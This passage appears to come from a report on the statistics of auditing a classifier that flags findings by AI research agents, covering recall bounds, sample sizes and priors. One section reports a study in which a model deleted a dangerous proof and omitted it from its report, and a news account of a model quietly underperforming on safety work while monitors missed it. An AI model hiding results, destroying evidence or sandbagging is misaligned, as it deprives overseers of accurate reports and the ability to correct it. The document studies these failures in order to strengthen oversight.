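| 20 | 20 | 235 | 83 | 27 |

Reading two outputs per project loses little precision unless ρ is high, so it is a reasonable compromise if it saves the experts time. The figures are approximate. On GSM-Symbolic, the simple formula underestimated the growth in the standard deviation by 13% to 21%, mainly because it doesn't account for drawing templates without replacement from a small pool. Drawing 40 projects from 1,940 should cause much less error of this kind.

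An audit that finds one miss on average can't estimate ρ from its own results, but older data can help. In Qiu's work on SWE-bench, the scores of ten earlier systems predicted the effect for a typical new system to within 3% in most of the designs tested. A laboratory could similarly use its 180 confirmed findings. If they come from 150 projects, clustering is probably weak, and if they come from 20, it is strong. This could still underestimate the clustering of misses, because all of a project's outputs may use terms the classifier doesn't recognise.

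Calculating ρ from the classifier's scores instead would be a mistake, because outputs with similar scores can differ in how likely they are to be misses. *The Exceedance Design Effect* (2026) shows how much the effective sample size can depend on the question being asked. In an experiment with documents, the same 1,000 rows were worth about 217 independent observations for a threshold at the median and about 621 for one at the 95th percentile.

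### Findings that never reach the list

All of this assumes that an agent leaves some trace of what it finds. In *GPT-5.6 won't be Oppenheimer* (November 2026), Kezin, hronir and Chua tested whether models would withhold a dangerous result. They told each model that it was an autonomous research agent and that it had discovered and verified a finding no human could make in a lifetime. The model had to report its progress to an organisation and could send no other message. They also told it that these reports often leaked to the military.

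Each prompt contained one main finding and two or three ordinary ones from the same field, which was mathematics, biology or physics. The researchers wrote eight main findings for each field, five of them dual-use, meaning that people could use them for good or harm. No prompt described a finding as dangerous, so the model had to work that out itself. One main finding was a fast method for factoring, which would break much of today's encryption.

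GPT-5.6 left the dangerous finding out of 93% of its reports. In 57% of the episodes it both deleted the finding and left it out of the report. In one mathematics episode it deleted the only copy of the factoring proof, read the routine files and reported only the ordinary findings. Three other models, Astra, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1, rarely deleted the finding and always said so in the report when they did.

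These percentages are a poor guide to how often agents hide findings in ordinary safety research. The researchers handed the model its discovery, warned it of a military leak and gave it only one way to communicate. The findings were also far more alarming than a method that cuts training costs by 20%, which an agent may see no reason to hide. But the experiment shows that a current model can decide on its own that people should not see a result, and that models differ greatly in how openly they act on such a decision. If a laboratory switches models between quarters, its measured elusion rate could fall just because the new agents leave more out of their outputs.

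Sampling logs as well as reports solves part of the problem. If an agent mentions a result in its working notes but leaves it out of the report, an expert can find it in the notes, and the output counts as a miss like any other. Deletion is harder to deal with because a log of commands may show that the agent deleted a file without showing what was in it. The laboratory therefore also needs storage that keeps old versions of files and that agents can't alter, so that reviewers can open whatever the agent deleted. If the agent thought of the result but never wrote it down, the only trace may be in its reasoning, and reviewers can find it there only if the laboratory keeps the reasoning and the agent reasons openly.

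If an agent chooses not to make a discovery, that discovery won't appear in any log. *OpenAI Finds GPT-6 Astra Quietly Holding Back on Internal Red-Teaming, Exploit Tasks* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra quietly underperforming on some safety research, and that the company's monitors mostly missed it. An expert reading such a run sees a weak result and has no obvious way to tell whether the agent could have done better.

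Suppose that, besides the 49 misses on the list, agents had made 60 capability-relevant findings and removed every trace of them. The experts would have seen 180 of 289 findings, or 62%, but even a perfect audit of the unflagged set would put recall at 79%. If those 60 findings no longer exist anywhere, they can't help anyone build a more capable model, though the laboratory has lost a warning about what its agents can discover. But if an agent left a finding out of its report and passed it to other agents, it could still influence their work, so the laboratory should also keep the messages agents send one another and let the reviewers read them.

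## Turning audit counts into a bound on missed findings

The experts read the 400 sampled outputs and count the misses. If the unflagged set holds 49 misses, as in the running example, that count will be 0, 1 or 2 about 92% of the time. The laboratory then has to infer from this small count how many misses all 19,400 unflagged outputs could contain.

As before, we assume that the experts label every output correctly. Experts do make mistakes, but ignoring those mistakes makes the arithmetic easier to follow. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) makes half of this assumption, that graders raise no false alarms, and calculates how many agent transcripts people must read without finding a violation before they can rule out a high violation rate.

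### No misses in 400

Let p be the elusion rate. An output drawn at random is not a miss with probability 1 − p, so a sample of 400 contains no misses with probability (1 − p)^400. The higher the elusion rate, the less likely an empty sample becomes. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which its probability has fallen to 5%:

(1 − p)^400 = 0.05

Taking the 400th root of both sides gives 1 − p = 0.99254, so p is 0.746%. At that rate, the 19,400 unflagged outputs would contain about 145 missed findings. Experts confirmed 180 findings among the flagged outputs, so recall is at least 180 / (180 + 145), or 55%.

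Taking natural logarithms of both sides simplifies the equation. The logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and for small p the logarithm of 1 − p is almost exactly −p, so the equation reduces to 400p = 3 and the bound is 3/400, or 0.75%. Statisticians call this the rule of three: if an event has not happened in n trials, the 95% upper bound on its rate is about 3/n. Eypasch (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, explained the rule to surgeons, some of whom were reporting series of keyhole operations in which no patient had lost a limb or died from an injury to a major blood vessel. Depending on the size of the series, the true rate could still have been as high as 4 in 1,000 or even 12 in 100. The rule works well even for small samples. With 20 patients it gives a bound of 15%, and the exact answer is 14%.

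The same bound applies to safety tests of AI models. Kaur calculates that a model which produces no harmful answers to 520 test prompts could still produce them at a rate of 0.57%, or about one in 174.

The 95% describes the procedure. If many laboratories ran such audits and calculated their bounds this way, at least 95% of the bounds would be at or above the true elusion rate. The calculation doesn't show that the rate in this audit has a 95% probability of being below 0.75%. If the unflagged set contained 49 misses, a sample would include none of them 36% of the time. With 100 misses this would happen 12% of the time, and with 300 only 0.2%. The experts found no misses in their sample, which is therefore quite compatible with 49 or 100 misses in the unflagged set and hardly compatible with 300.

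The 5% cut-off is a convention, and other choices give noticeably different answers from the same 400 readings:

| Confidence level | Upper bound on elusion rate | Misses | Recall at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90%, one-sided | 0.57% | 111 | 62% |
| 95%, one-sided | 0.75% | 145 | 55% |
| 95%, two-sided | 0.92% | 178 | 50% |
| 99%, one-sided | 1.14% | 222 | 45% |

A two-sided 95% interval allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end, so its upper end is higher than the one-sided bound. People mix these conventions in practice. *SignalCount* (2026), which describes a service for estimating how many records in a large collection meet a condition, uses a one-sided 90% bound when no record in the sample meets the condition and 95% intervals otherwise. It never reports an upper end below 1%. For a sample of 400, that minimum is more cautious than every row in the table except the last.

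### One miss or more

If the experts find a miss, the calculation has to allow for it. The upper bound is now the rate at which a sample of 400 would contain one miss or none just 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^400 + 400p(1 − p)^399 = 0.05

The first term is the probability of no misses. The second is the probability of exactly one, which could be any of the 400 outputs. The solution is p = 1.18%, or about 229 misses, and recall is at least 180 / (180 + 229), or 44%. In general, for x misses in a sample of n, the bound is the value of p that solves

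P(0) + P(1) + … + P(x) = 0.05

where P(k), the binomial probability of exactly k misses, is C(n, k) p^k (1 − p)^(n − k), and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k outputs from n. This is the Clopper-Pearson bound, named after two statisticians who published the method in 1934. Any statistics package will calculate it. For the running example it gives:

| Misses found in 400 | Estimated misses | Estimated recall | Upper bound on elusion rate | Misses at the bound | Recall at least |
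|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100% | 0.75% | 145 | 55% |
| 1 | 48.5 | 79% | 1.18% | 229 | 44% |
| 2 | 97 | 65% | 1.57% | 304 | 37% |
| 3 | 145.5 | 55% | 1.93% | 374 | 32% |

The estimates multiply the sample's miss rate by 19,400, so each miss found adds 48.5 outputs to the estimated total. A single disputed label can therefore lower the estimated recall from 100% to 79%. The lower bound on recall also falls, from 55% to 44%, but it is well below 100% even when the audit finds no misses.

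A laboratory that reports only its estimated recall has an incentive to audit fewer outputs. Webber (2012), in *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals*, points out that people who evaluate their own search can lower the risk of finding a missed document by drawing a smaller sample. If the unflagged set contains 49 misses, a sample of 100 has a 78% chance of producing an estimated recall of 100%, compared with 36% for a sample of 400. Reporting a lower bound on recall removes this advantage, because when a sample of 100 contains no misses, the bound still allows for up to 573 misses in the unflagged set and a recall as low as 24%.

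The formula holds only if the sample size is fixed in advance. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026) applies the same bound to false alarms in a detector of AI-written text, and notes that an auditor who uses the results so far to decide whether to continue sampling needs a sequential method instead.

### The correction for a finite list

The binomial formula treats each of the 400 draws as if it came from an endless supply of outputs. But the list has 19,400 entries, and the computer never draws one twice. The exact calculation uses the hypergeometric distribution, which describes draws without replacement. If the list holds N outputs, M of them misses, a sample of n contains exactly x misses with probability

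C(M, x) × C(N − M, n − x) / C(N, n)

When the experts find no misses, there is an easier way to see the bound. They leave 19,000 of the 19,400 outputs unread, so the probability that the first miss is among the unread outputs is 19,000/19,400. If it is, the probability that the second is also unread is 18,999/19,399, and so on. Multiplying these fractions gives 5.03% for 143 misses and 4.92% for 144. The upper bound is therefore 143 misses, compared with 145 from the binomial formula. If the experts find one miss, the bound is 227 instead of 229. Each difference changes recall by less than half a percentage point.

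*Optimal and fast confidence intervals for hypergeometric successes* (Bartroff, Lorden and Wang, 2021) extends this reasoning to two-sided intervals. For every possible M, the method finds the shortest range of sample counts that would occur at least 95% of the time. The interval consists of every M whose range includes the count the auditors saw. Avoiding gaps in the interval takes some care, and the researchers provide free software that does this.

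The correction matters when the experts read a large share of the list. Suppose a laboratory audits a small project with 800 unflagged outputs, and the experts read 400 of them and find no misses. The binomial formula gives an upper bound of about six misses, while the hypergeometric formula gives four. Each miss has roughly an even chance of being in the sample, so if there were five, the sample would contain none of them only 3% of the time. If the experts read all 800 outputs, the exact bound is zero, but the binomial formula still gives about three. Ignoring the correction makes the bound too high rather than too low, so the simpler formula is good enough for the running example.

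### Why "plus or minus" fails

Most people learn a different interval, in which the estimate has a margin of error on either side. For a sample rate r, the usual 95% margin is

1.96 × √(r(1 − r)/n)

This is the Wald interval, which relies on the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent observations follows a bell-shaped curve. With one miss in 400, it runs from −0.24% to 0.74%. A negative rate is impossible, and the upper end is about half the 1.39% that an exact two-sided interval gives. With no misses, r and the margin are both zero, so the interval is 0% to 0%, and a laboratory that used it would conclude from 400 readings that the other 19,000 outputs contain no missed findings.

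That is common when misses are rare. In the running example, the sample contains no misses 36% of the time, and the resulting interval of 0% to 0% excludes the true rate. The "95%" interval therefore contains the true rate only about 64% of the time. Even with a sample of 400, the number of misses is usually 0, 1 or 2, and a bell curve describes such a count poorly. The approximation can't be good until the sample contains a fair number of misses.

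*Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion* (Brown, Cai and DasGupta, 2001) shows that the Wald interval's coverage (how often it contains the true value) is erratic in far more situations than people had realised, and that textbook rules about when it is safe are unreliable. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) finds the same problem in small tests of language models. Of the methods it compares, only Bayesian intervals and the Wilson interval had roughly the right coverage in small samples.

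The Wilson interval is a reasonable choice for two-sided statements, but an audit mainly needs an upper bound, and Webber notes that the one-sided version is systematically biased. With no misses in 400, it gives an upper bound of 0.67%, which is lower than the exact 0.75%. Clopper-Pearson intervals are wider than they need to be. In Webber's example with samples of 20, the 95% intervals contain the true value 97.7% of the time on average. For a limit on how many findings went unread, a bound that is too high seems better than one that is too low.

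### When the flagged set is also a sample

In the example so far, the experts have read all 600 flagged outputs, so the 180 in the recall formula is known. The number of misses is the only unknown, and its highest plausible value gives the lowest plausible recall. If the experts had time to read only 200 of the 600 and found 60 relevant, the estimate would still be 180, but the true number could plausibly be 150 or 210. A bound on the elusion rate would then cover only part of the uncertainty, so recall would need its own interval.

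Pooling everything the experts found and treating recall as a simple proportion gives far too narrow an interval, because the findings don't carry equal weight. Suppose the experts also found one miss among the 400 unflagged outputs, bringing the total to 61 relevant outputs. Each flagged finding represents 3 outputs, while the one miss represents 48.5. Treating recall as a simple proportion of those 61, with an estimate of 79%, gives a margin of about 10 points, or an interval of 69% to 89%. But recall could be as low as 44%, even if the experts had read the whole flagged set.

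Webber tested nine methods, including this one, on simulated searches. In a scenario modelled on large legal collections with few relevant documents, the pooled interval contained the true recall 70% of the time instead of the intended 95%. An interval based on the normal distribution contained it 86% of the time. But on data from a 2009 public evaluation of legal search systems, that method gave one team's recall a 95% interval of 49% to 107%. Recall can't exceed 100%, and this team's had to be lower because it had missed several documents known to be relevant.

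The estimate itself can also be too high on average. In another of Webber's examples, a search retrieves 1,000 relevant documents and misses 3,000, so its recall is 25%. Auditors who read 100 retrieved and 100 unretrieved documents get an average estimate of 31%. This happens because a sample of unretrieved documents with unusually few relevant ones raises the estimate much more than a sample with unusually many lowers it. About one time in twenty, the sample contains no relevant documents, and the estimated recall is 100%.

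The method Webber recommends works by simulation:

1. For the flagged set, calculate how probable each possible number of relevant outputs is, given the sample.
2. Do the same for the unflagged set.
3. Draw one number at random from each distribution and calculate recall from the pair.
4. Repeat this 40,000 times, sort the results, and cut off 2.5% at each end.

This takes about 50 milliseconds on an ordinary computer, and in all three of Webber's scenarios the intervals contained the true recall 95% of the time on average. Coverage was lower in some cases, so Webber recommends an exact method for anyone who needs guaranteed minimum coverage. He tested only two-sided intervals, though he expects a one-sided version to work well.

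A laboratory can get a guaranteed lower bound on recall by a cruder method. It calculates separate 97.5% bounds for the flagged and unflagged outputs, so that each has at most a 2.5% chance of being wrong and the two together at most 5%. If 60 of 200 sampled flagged outputs are relevant, the whole flagged set contains at least about 150 relevant outputs. If an audit of 400 unflagged outputs finds no misses, there are at most 178 misses in total. Recall is then at least 150 / (150 + 178), or 46%. The bound was 55% when the experts had read every flagged output, so skipping 400 of them lowers it by about nine percentage points.

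### What a prior adds

A bound from one sample leaves out what the laboratory already knows, for example from auditing the same classifier last quarter. Bayesian statistics combines such knowledge with the new count. The analyst writes down a prior, a probability distribution for the elusion rate before the audit, and updates it with the sample to get a posterior. If one accepts the prior, the posterior supports statements such as "there is a 95% probability that the rate is below 0.4%", which a confidence bound does not.

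For rates like this, analysts usually choose a beta distribution, written Beta(a, b). It behaves like the memory of an earlier sample with a misses and b irrelevant outputs. Updating is just addition: after x misses in n outputs, Beta(a, b) becomes Beta(a + x, b + n − x). The posterior mean is the first number divided by the sum of the two. With no misses in 400, five starting points give quite different answers:

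| Prior | Meaning | 95% upper limit on elusion rate | Misses | Recall at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No prior | Exact bound, for comparison | 0.75% | 145 | 55% |
| Beta(1, 1) | Every rate from 0% to 100% equally likely | 0.74% | 144 | 55% |
| Beta(0.5, 0.5) | The Jeffreys prior, a standard "neutral" choice | 0.48% | 93 | 66% |
| Beta(1, 399) | Like an earlier audit with one miss in 400 | 0.37% | 73 | 71% |
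| Beta(4, 396) | Like an earlier audit with four misses in 400 | 0.97% | 188 | 49% |

The priors in the second and third rows are both meant to express ignorance, yet they differ by 11 points of recall. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) reports a similar disagreement in a medical example. None of 167 patients had a serious reaction to a new contrast agent, a substance that makes scans easier to read. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 1.8% on the risk. Priors that analysts regard as uninformative gave upper limits anywhere from almost zero to 1.8%. These priors also put half their weight on risks above 50%, which nobody believed. The older agent caused such reactions in 0.15% of patients, and a prior built around that figure gave an upper limit of 0.11%.

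The prior determines the bound here because a sample with no misses provides too little information to outweigh it. Its influence shrinks when the sample contains more misses. If the experts had read 4,000 outputs and found ten misses, the upper bound on misses in the unflagged set would be 82 with Beta(1, 1) and 79 with Beta(0.5, 0.5). An informative prior equivalent to 400 earlier readings would also matter much less with 4,000 new ones.

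Winkler and colleagues argue that analysts should be candid about what they know rather than conservative, because a cautious estimate can lead someone to understate a risk when they use it in another calculation. Smith, one of the coauthors, had a newborn daughter who was the first to test positive in an experimental screening programme for metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negatives. The rule of three gave an upper bound on the test's false-positive rate. Using that bound as the actual rate put her chance of having the disorder at 1.8%, while using the posterior mean put it at 5.3%. The bound gave the lower figure because it overstated how often the test produces false positives.

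Similarly, an audit's upper bound is suitable for claiming that recall is at least some value, but not for planning how to use the experts' time. Suppose the laboratory is deciding whether to have its experts read another 1,000 unflagged outputs. If it uses the upper bound of 0.75% as a forecast, it will expect them to find seven or eight misses. But if last quarter's audit found one miss in 400 and this one found none, the posterior mean is 1/800, and the laboratory should expect about one.

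There are still good reasons to be wary of priors. Last quarter's audit is a guide to this quarter only if the classifier and the agents are much the same, and a laboratory that has just switched to a new model has little reason to assume that. Priors also let people choose the answer they want. For a sample with no findings, the table's first informative prior gives 71% recall and the second gives 49%, and an engineer who built the classifier may sincerely prefer the first. The Jeffreys prior is more neutral, but its upper limit is not a guarantee. If the true elusion rate were 0.6%, about 9% of samples would contain no findings, and for each of those the Jeffreys limit of 0.48% would be too low. It is safest to use the exact bound for the claim about recall, and a prior agreed before the draw for forecasts.

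### Deal Genius v. O2COOL

The patent dispute described earlier provides real counts for this calculation. Deal Genius reported in March 2023 that it had sampled 2,397 documents, two of which were relevant, from an unselected set of 590,706. By June that set had grown to 662,502, and Deal Genius did not explain why its figures had varied. Favro used the June total to estimate about 530 missed documents, but the sample came from the March set, for which the estimate is 2/2,397 × 590,706, or 493. Nobody sampled the 71,796 documents added later, so the audit provides no direct evidence about them.

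Both numbers also need an interval, which the ruling doesn't give. The exact one-sided 95% upper bound for two relevant documents in 2,397 is 0.26%, or about 1,550 documents. An exact two-sided interval runs from about 60 to 1,780. The Wald interval runs from −190 to 1,176, and its lower limit is impossible because Deal Genius already had two of the documents.

Favro says lawyers usually choose a sample size that gives 95% confidence and a margin of error of two percentage points either way, which takes 1,000 to 2,400 documents. That margin is useful when perhaps half the documents are relevant, but two percentage points of 590,706 documents is almost 12,000, about 24 times the number Deal Genius was estimated to have missed. Because relevant documents were rare, the sample supported a much tighter bound than the nominal margin, and the lawyers could have calculated it without reviewing more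 documents.

The ruling doesn't estimate recall, which would have helped because the same elusion rate, 0.08%, is consistent with very different levels of recall. Deal Genius had produced 54 documents after redoing its searches in March. If those were all the relevant documents the searches had found, recall was about 54 / (54 + 493), or 10%. But Deal Genius had earlier handed over well over two thousand additional documents after its first searches proved incomplete. If 2,000 of those were relevant and are counted too, recall was above 80%.

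### The bioRxiv screen

The other case is closer to research agents because it involves searching scientific papers for risky findings. *The Biosecurity Blind Spot* (Sharma, Singh and colleagues, 2026) looked for dual-use biology in 52,713 papers from 2024 and 2025 on bioRxiv, a website where biologists post work before peer review. A word filter searched titles and abstracts for the names of dangerous pathogens and toxins, certain laboratory techniques, and terms from government policy. It kept 2,361 papers, or 4.5%. A language model, GPT-4.1, then scored the 1,000 most recent of these from 0 to 5 on 17 criteria, such as whether the work made a pathogen more lethal. Over three runs, 232 papers averaged 3 or more on at least one criterion.

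The word filter here serves as the flag, and the 50,352 papers it excluded are the unflagged set. The researchers drew 500 of those at random and had language models score them to check for false alarms, since they expected papers without any of the listed words to contain nothing of concern. The average score was 0.02, compared with 1.16 for those GPT-4.1 had scored among the papers the filter kept.

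The random sample of excluded papers would also suit an elusion test, but the test requires a count of qualifying papers, and the researchers report only the average score. An average of 0.02 across 500 papers and 17 criteria adds up to about 170 points. A paper needs only 3 points on one criterion to qualify, so in principle as many as 56 of the 500 could have done so. The real number is probably far lower, since scores of 1 and 2 must account for some of the points.

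Suppose, though, that all 500 were clean. The upper bound is then 0.6%, and 0.6% of 50,352 is about 300 papers. If the share of qualifying papers among the 1,000 that GPT-4.1 scored holds for all 2,361, the filter kept about 548 qualifying papers. Its recall would be at least 548 / (548 + 300), or 65%. But 548 is itself an estimate from a sample, and allowing for this with the two 97.5% bounds lowers the figure to just under 60%. The 1,000 papers were also the most recent, not a random sample, so their share may not hold for the rest.

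No human labelled any of the 500 papers, and the models scored them from titles and abstracts alone. The bound of 300 therefore applies to papers whose abstracts a language model would score highly. The filter and the models would both miss a paper with a harmless abstract and a dangerous methods section. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge both limitations, and that a word filter inevitably misses relevant work that uses different words. A biologist could start to measure how much the filter misses by reading those 500 papers in full.

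## How much confidence a review budget buys

A laboratory planning an audit has to decide what it wants to claim, then work out how many outputs its experts must read to support that claim. If an expert needs 30 minutes to read an output with its code and logs, the 400 readings in the running example take 200 hours. The half-hour is an assumption, and Levine suggests timing reviewers on an early sample to forecast the rest. A few hard cases can raise the average a lot. If one output in twenty needs three extra hours, the total rises to 260 hours.

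In the running example, the laboratory needs roughly 9,100 readings to estimate recall within a few percentage points, 2,600 to show that recall is above some minimum, and 320 to find out only whether the classifier has failed badly.

### Estimating recall

The direct method draws outputs at random from everything the agents produced. Experts pick out the capability-relevant ones and work out what share of them the classifier flagged. If true recall is R and the sample contains k capability-relevant outputs, that share varies from sample to sample with a standard deviation of √(R(1 − R)/k). The 95% margin of error, w, is 1.96 times as large, so

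k = 3.84 × R(1 − R) / w²

(The bell curve is a fair approximation here because k is usually in the hundreds.) To find k capability-relevant outputs, the experts must read about k divided by the prevalence:

readings = 3.84 × R(1 − R) / (w² × prevalence)

Halving the margin of error quadruples the number of outputs to review, and halving the prevalence doubles it. R(1 − R) is largest at 50% recall, where a margin of 5 points requires k = 385 capability-relevant outputs. Lawyers often round this to 400 and use 400 / prevalence as a rule of thumb for the number of documents to review. *Confirming Recall Adequacy With Unbiased Multi-Stage Acceptance Testing* (Dimm, 2017) calculates 4,000 documents at 10% prevalence and 40,000 at 1%. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) uses the unrounded 385 and gets 38,500 at 1%. The rule overestimates the review needed for a good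 classifier, since k falls to about 140 when recall is 90%.

With a prevalence of 1.1%, the rule gives a sample of about 35,000 readings for a quarter, but the agents produced only 20,000 outputs. The rule assumes a collection much larger than the sample, and it ignores the 600 flagged outputs that the experts have already read. They know about 180 findings from those, so they only have to estimate the number of misses. If they read a fraction f of the unflagged set, that estimate has a variance of about 49(1 − f)/f. Estimating the true recall of 79% within 5 points would require reading about 9,100 unflagged outputs, which takes 4,600 hours. A margin of 10 points would require about 3,500 readings.

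Legal guidance recommends samples of similar size. Hedin (2023), in *Model Protocol of Electronically Stored Information (ESI)*, suggests sampling 2,230 unretrieved documents when prevalence is at least 10%, 9,570 when it is between 1% and 2%, and 12,050 when it is below 1%. Hedin also relaxes the target as prevalence falls, so that in the lowest band only half of the possible results considered have a margin within 10 points. Hedin regards these samples as manageable, which may be true for lawyers who spend a few minutes on each document. At half an hour each, 9,570 research outputs would take about 4,800 hours.

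### Showing that recall is above a floor

Showing that a rate is within a limit takes much less reading than estimating it precisely. Levine calls this acceptance sampling, a method from quality control in manufacturing. Checking 29 documents and finding no errors is enough to show with 95% confidence that a reviewer's error rate is below 10%.

Suppose the laboratory wants to claim that recall is at least 90%. With 180 confirmed findings, at most 20 misses may remain, because 180 / (180 + 20) is 90%. The audit has to rule out 21 or more. If the experts read a random fraction f of the unflagged set, each miss has a probability of 1 − f of being left out of the sample, and the probability that all 21 are left out is about (1 − f)^21. This probability is 5% when f = 13.3%, or about 2,600 outputs. The experts must find no misses in those outputs to support the claim. Reading them takes 1,300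 hours, or about two and a half people working full-time for the quarter.

Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026), in *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation*, give the general formula:

readings = N × (1 − δ^(1/m))

N is the size of the unflagged set, m is the smallest number of misses the audit must rule out, and δ is the accepted risk of error, here 5%. For other floors the formula gives:

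| Recall at least | Misses that may remain | Readings, all clean | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 9 | 5,000 | 2,500 |
| 90% | 20 | 2,600 | 1,300 |
| 80% | 45 | 1,200 | 610 |
| 70% | 77 | 730 | 365 |
| 50% | 180 | 320 | 160 |

The share of the unflagged set that experts must read depends only on m, the number of misses the audit must rule out, so claims about rare findings require reading a large share. If only major findings count, there are 40 confirmed findings, and the flag can miss at most four others and still catch 90% of the total. Ruling out five misses would take about 8,700 readings, or 45% of the unflagged set.

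Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari also prove a limit on how much a cleverer design could reduce the reading. Suppose the experts read T of the N outputs, find no misses and report that fewer than m remain. If m misses had been hidden at random among the N outputs, the experts would have had at most an mT/N chance of reading any of them. If they had read none, they would have made the same report, and it would have been wrong. To keep the risk of error at 5%, they must read at least 0.95 × N/m outputs on average, which is about 880 for the 90% floor, even if they choose each output based on what they have already read. The simple audit's 2,600 readings are about three times this minimum. The proof allows the misses to be anywhere, and the next section considers what a laboratory can gain by sampling more heavily where they are likely.

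### The chance of passing

Suppose the classifier is better than the claim requires and has missed only nine findings, so its recall is 95%. The audit of 2,600 outputs passes only if none of the nine is in the sample, which has a probability of 0.867^9, or 28%. The audit therefore has low statistical power in this case, meaning it is unlikely to confirm a claim that is true. Recall would have to be about 97% for the audit to have an even chance of passing.

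An audit that tolerates a few misses in its sample has more power, but it needs a larger sample to keep the same 5% risk of passing a classifier whose recall is below 90%:

| Misses allowed in the sample | Readings | Hours | Chance of passing, 98% recall (4 misses) | Chance of passing, 95% recall (9 misses) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,600 | 1,300 | 57% | 28% |
| 1 | 4,000 | 2,000 | 81% | 42% |
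| 2 | 5,200 | 2,600 | 94% | 54% |
| 5 | 8,500 | 4,200 | 100% | 85% |

The laboratory must choose one of these rows before drawing the sample. If it read 2,600 outputs and extended the audit to 4,000 under the second row whenever it found one miss, it would pass a classifier with 21 misses about 8% of the time instead of 5%.

Dimm objects to zero-miss tests for the same reason. For a floor of 70% and a 2.5% risk of error, such a test needs only about 12 / prevalence readings, but it fails more often than it passes unless true recall is above 94%. Dimm proposes a test in up to five stages, with limits that keep the overall risk fixed. To check whether recall is above or below 75%, reviewers first sample until they have 25 relevant documents. They accept the search if it had found at least 24 of them, reject it if it had found 14 or fewer, and otherwise keep sampling, testing again at 50, 100,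 200 and finally 400 relevant documents.

When true recall is 90%, this test stops after about 50 relevant documents on average. At 1% prevalence, that means reading about 5,000 documents instead of 40,000, which still takes 2,500 hours at half an hour per document.

### Detecting a serious failure

Four hundred readings can't support a claim of 90% recall, but they are quite good at revealing a classifier that misses half of the findings or more. The laboratory needs to decide in advance how many misses in the sample will count as an alarm:

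| True recall | Misses in the unflagged set | Chance of finding at least one | Chance of finding at least two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 9 | 17% | 1% |
| 79% | 49 | 64% | 27% |
| 50% | 180 | 98% | 89% |
| 32% | 388 | almost 100% | almost 100% |

If an alarm only leads someone to investigate the classifier, one miss is a sensible trigger, because a false alarm causes little disruption. If an alarm stops every agent's work for a week, the laboratory may prefer to wait for two misses and accept that it will overlook a classifier with 50% recall about one time in nine.

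### What a clean sample establishes

The next table gives the lowest recall consistent, at 95% confidence, with a sample that contains no misses. The unflagged set stays at 19,400 outputs while the number of confirmed findings varies. The percentage beside each number is its share of all 20,000 outputs, and the prevalence of findings is at least that high.

| Clean readings | Hours | Most misses not ruled out | 20 confirmed (0.1%) | 60 confirmed (0.3%) | 180 confirmed (0.9%) | 400 confirmed (2%) |
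|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 571 | 3% | 10% | 24% | 41% |
| 400 | 200 | 143 | 12% | 30% | 56% | 74% |
| 1,000 | 500 | 56 | 26% | 52% | 76% | 88% |
| 3,000 | 1,500 | 17 | 54% | 78% | 91% | 96% |

(These figures use the exact calculation for a finite list, so 400 clean readings give 56% here rather than the 55% from the simpler formula.)

If the sample contains no missed findings, the same 200 hours support a recall floor of 74% when findings are common and 12% when they are rare. But such a clean sample is less likely when findings are common. With 400 confirmed findings and a recall of 79%, the flag would miss about 106 findings, and a random sample of 400 unflagged outputs would contain none of them only 11% of the time, compared with 36% in the running example.

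### Why a fixed sample size misleads

Many audits skip this planning and take a sample with "95% confidence and a 5% margin of error". In *The eDiscovery Medicine Show*, Grossman and Cormack (2021) point out that this is a roundabout way of describing a random sample of 385 documents, and argue that it wrongly suggests the same margin applies to recall. In their view, a sample of 385, or even 2,400, may reveal a major failure but can't guarantee success.

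As in the Deal Genius case, a margin of five percentage points greatly overstates the uncertainty in the elusion rate when misses are rare. In the running example, five percentage points of the unflagged set is 970 outputs, but a sample of 385 with no misses rules out more than about 150 misses in the whole set. The same margin greatly understates the uncertainty in recall, which could be anywhere from 55% to 100% given that sample.

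ACEDS's *There Is No One Size Fits All Sample Size Appropriate for TAR* compares two reviews with 100,000 unread documents each. In both, a sample of 383 unread documents contains five relevant ones, which implies that the review missed between 400 and 3,000. One review had already found 30,000 relevant documents, so its recall is between 91% and 99%. The other had found only 4,000, so its recall is between 57% and 91%.

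Adding a second sample, from the flagged outputs, doesn't solve the problem. Some lawyers proposed estimating recall from two samples of 385, one for the numerator and one for the denominator. According to Dimm, an earlier simulation by Grossman and Cormack found that such estimates were off by 25 percentage points or more at 1% prevalence.

ACEDS recommends starting from a minimum acceptable recall instead. If that minimum is 75%, the second review can miss at most 1,333 documents, an elusion rate of 1.33%. If the lawyers expect a rate of 0.65%, they can sample 1,078 documents and accept up to seven relevant ones. This plan is better, but it ignores statistical power. Even if the true rate is 0.65%, the sample will contain more than seven relevant documents about 40% of the time.

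### When the claim costs too much

The easiest response is to make a weaker claim. Lowering the floor from 90% to 80% more than halves the number of outputs to read, to about 1,200. Lowering the confidence level from 95% to 90% helps less, since a 90% floor would still require reading about 2,000 outputs without finding a miss. The laboratory could also pool audit results from several quarters, which a later section discusses.

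Sometimes the review budget can't support the claim because the claim is false. With 49 misses, the running example's classifier has a recall of 79%, and it would pass the audit for a 90% floor about once in a thousand attempts. The laboratory then needs to catch more findings, for example by lowering the flagging threshold. Suppose the classifier flags another 2,000 outputs, and 40 of the 49 misses are among them. The experts spend 1,000 hours reading these outputs, and recall rises to 96%. A zero-miss audit for the 90% floor now takes about 2,000 readings, but the classifier still has only a 34% chance of passing.

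A small audit can therefore lead a laboratory to lower the threshold further than it needs to, because only a classifier with almost no misses will pass reliably. Lewis, Yang and Frieder (2021), in *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews*, found the same trade-off in legal searches, where lawyers read documents in order of likely relevance until a random sample indicates that they have found enough. With a small sample, they must read well past their target before they can be confident they have reached it. In almost all the scenarios Lewis and colleagues tested, a larger sample lowered the total cost.

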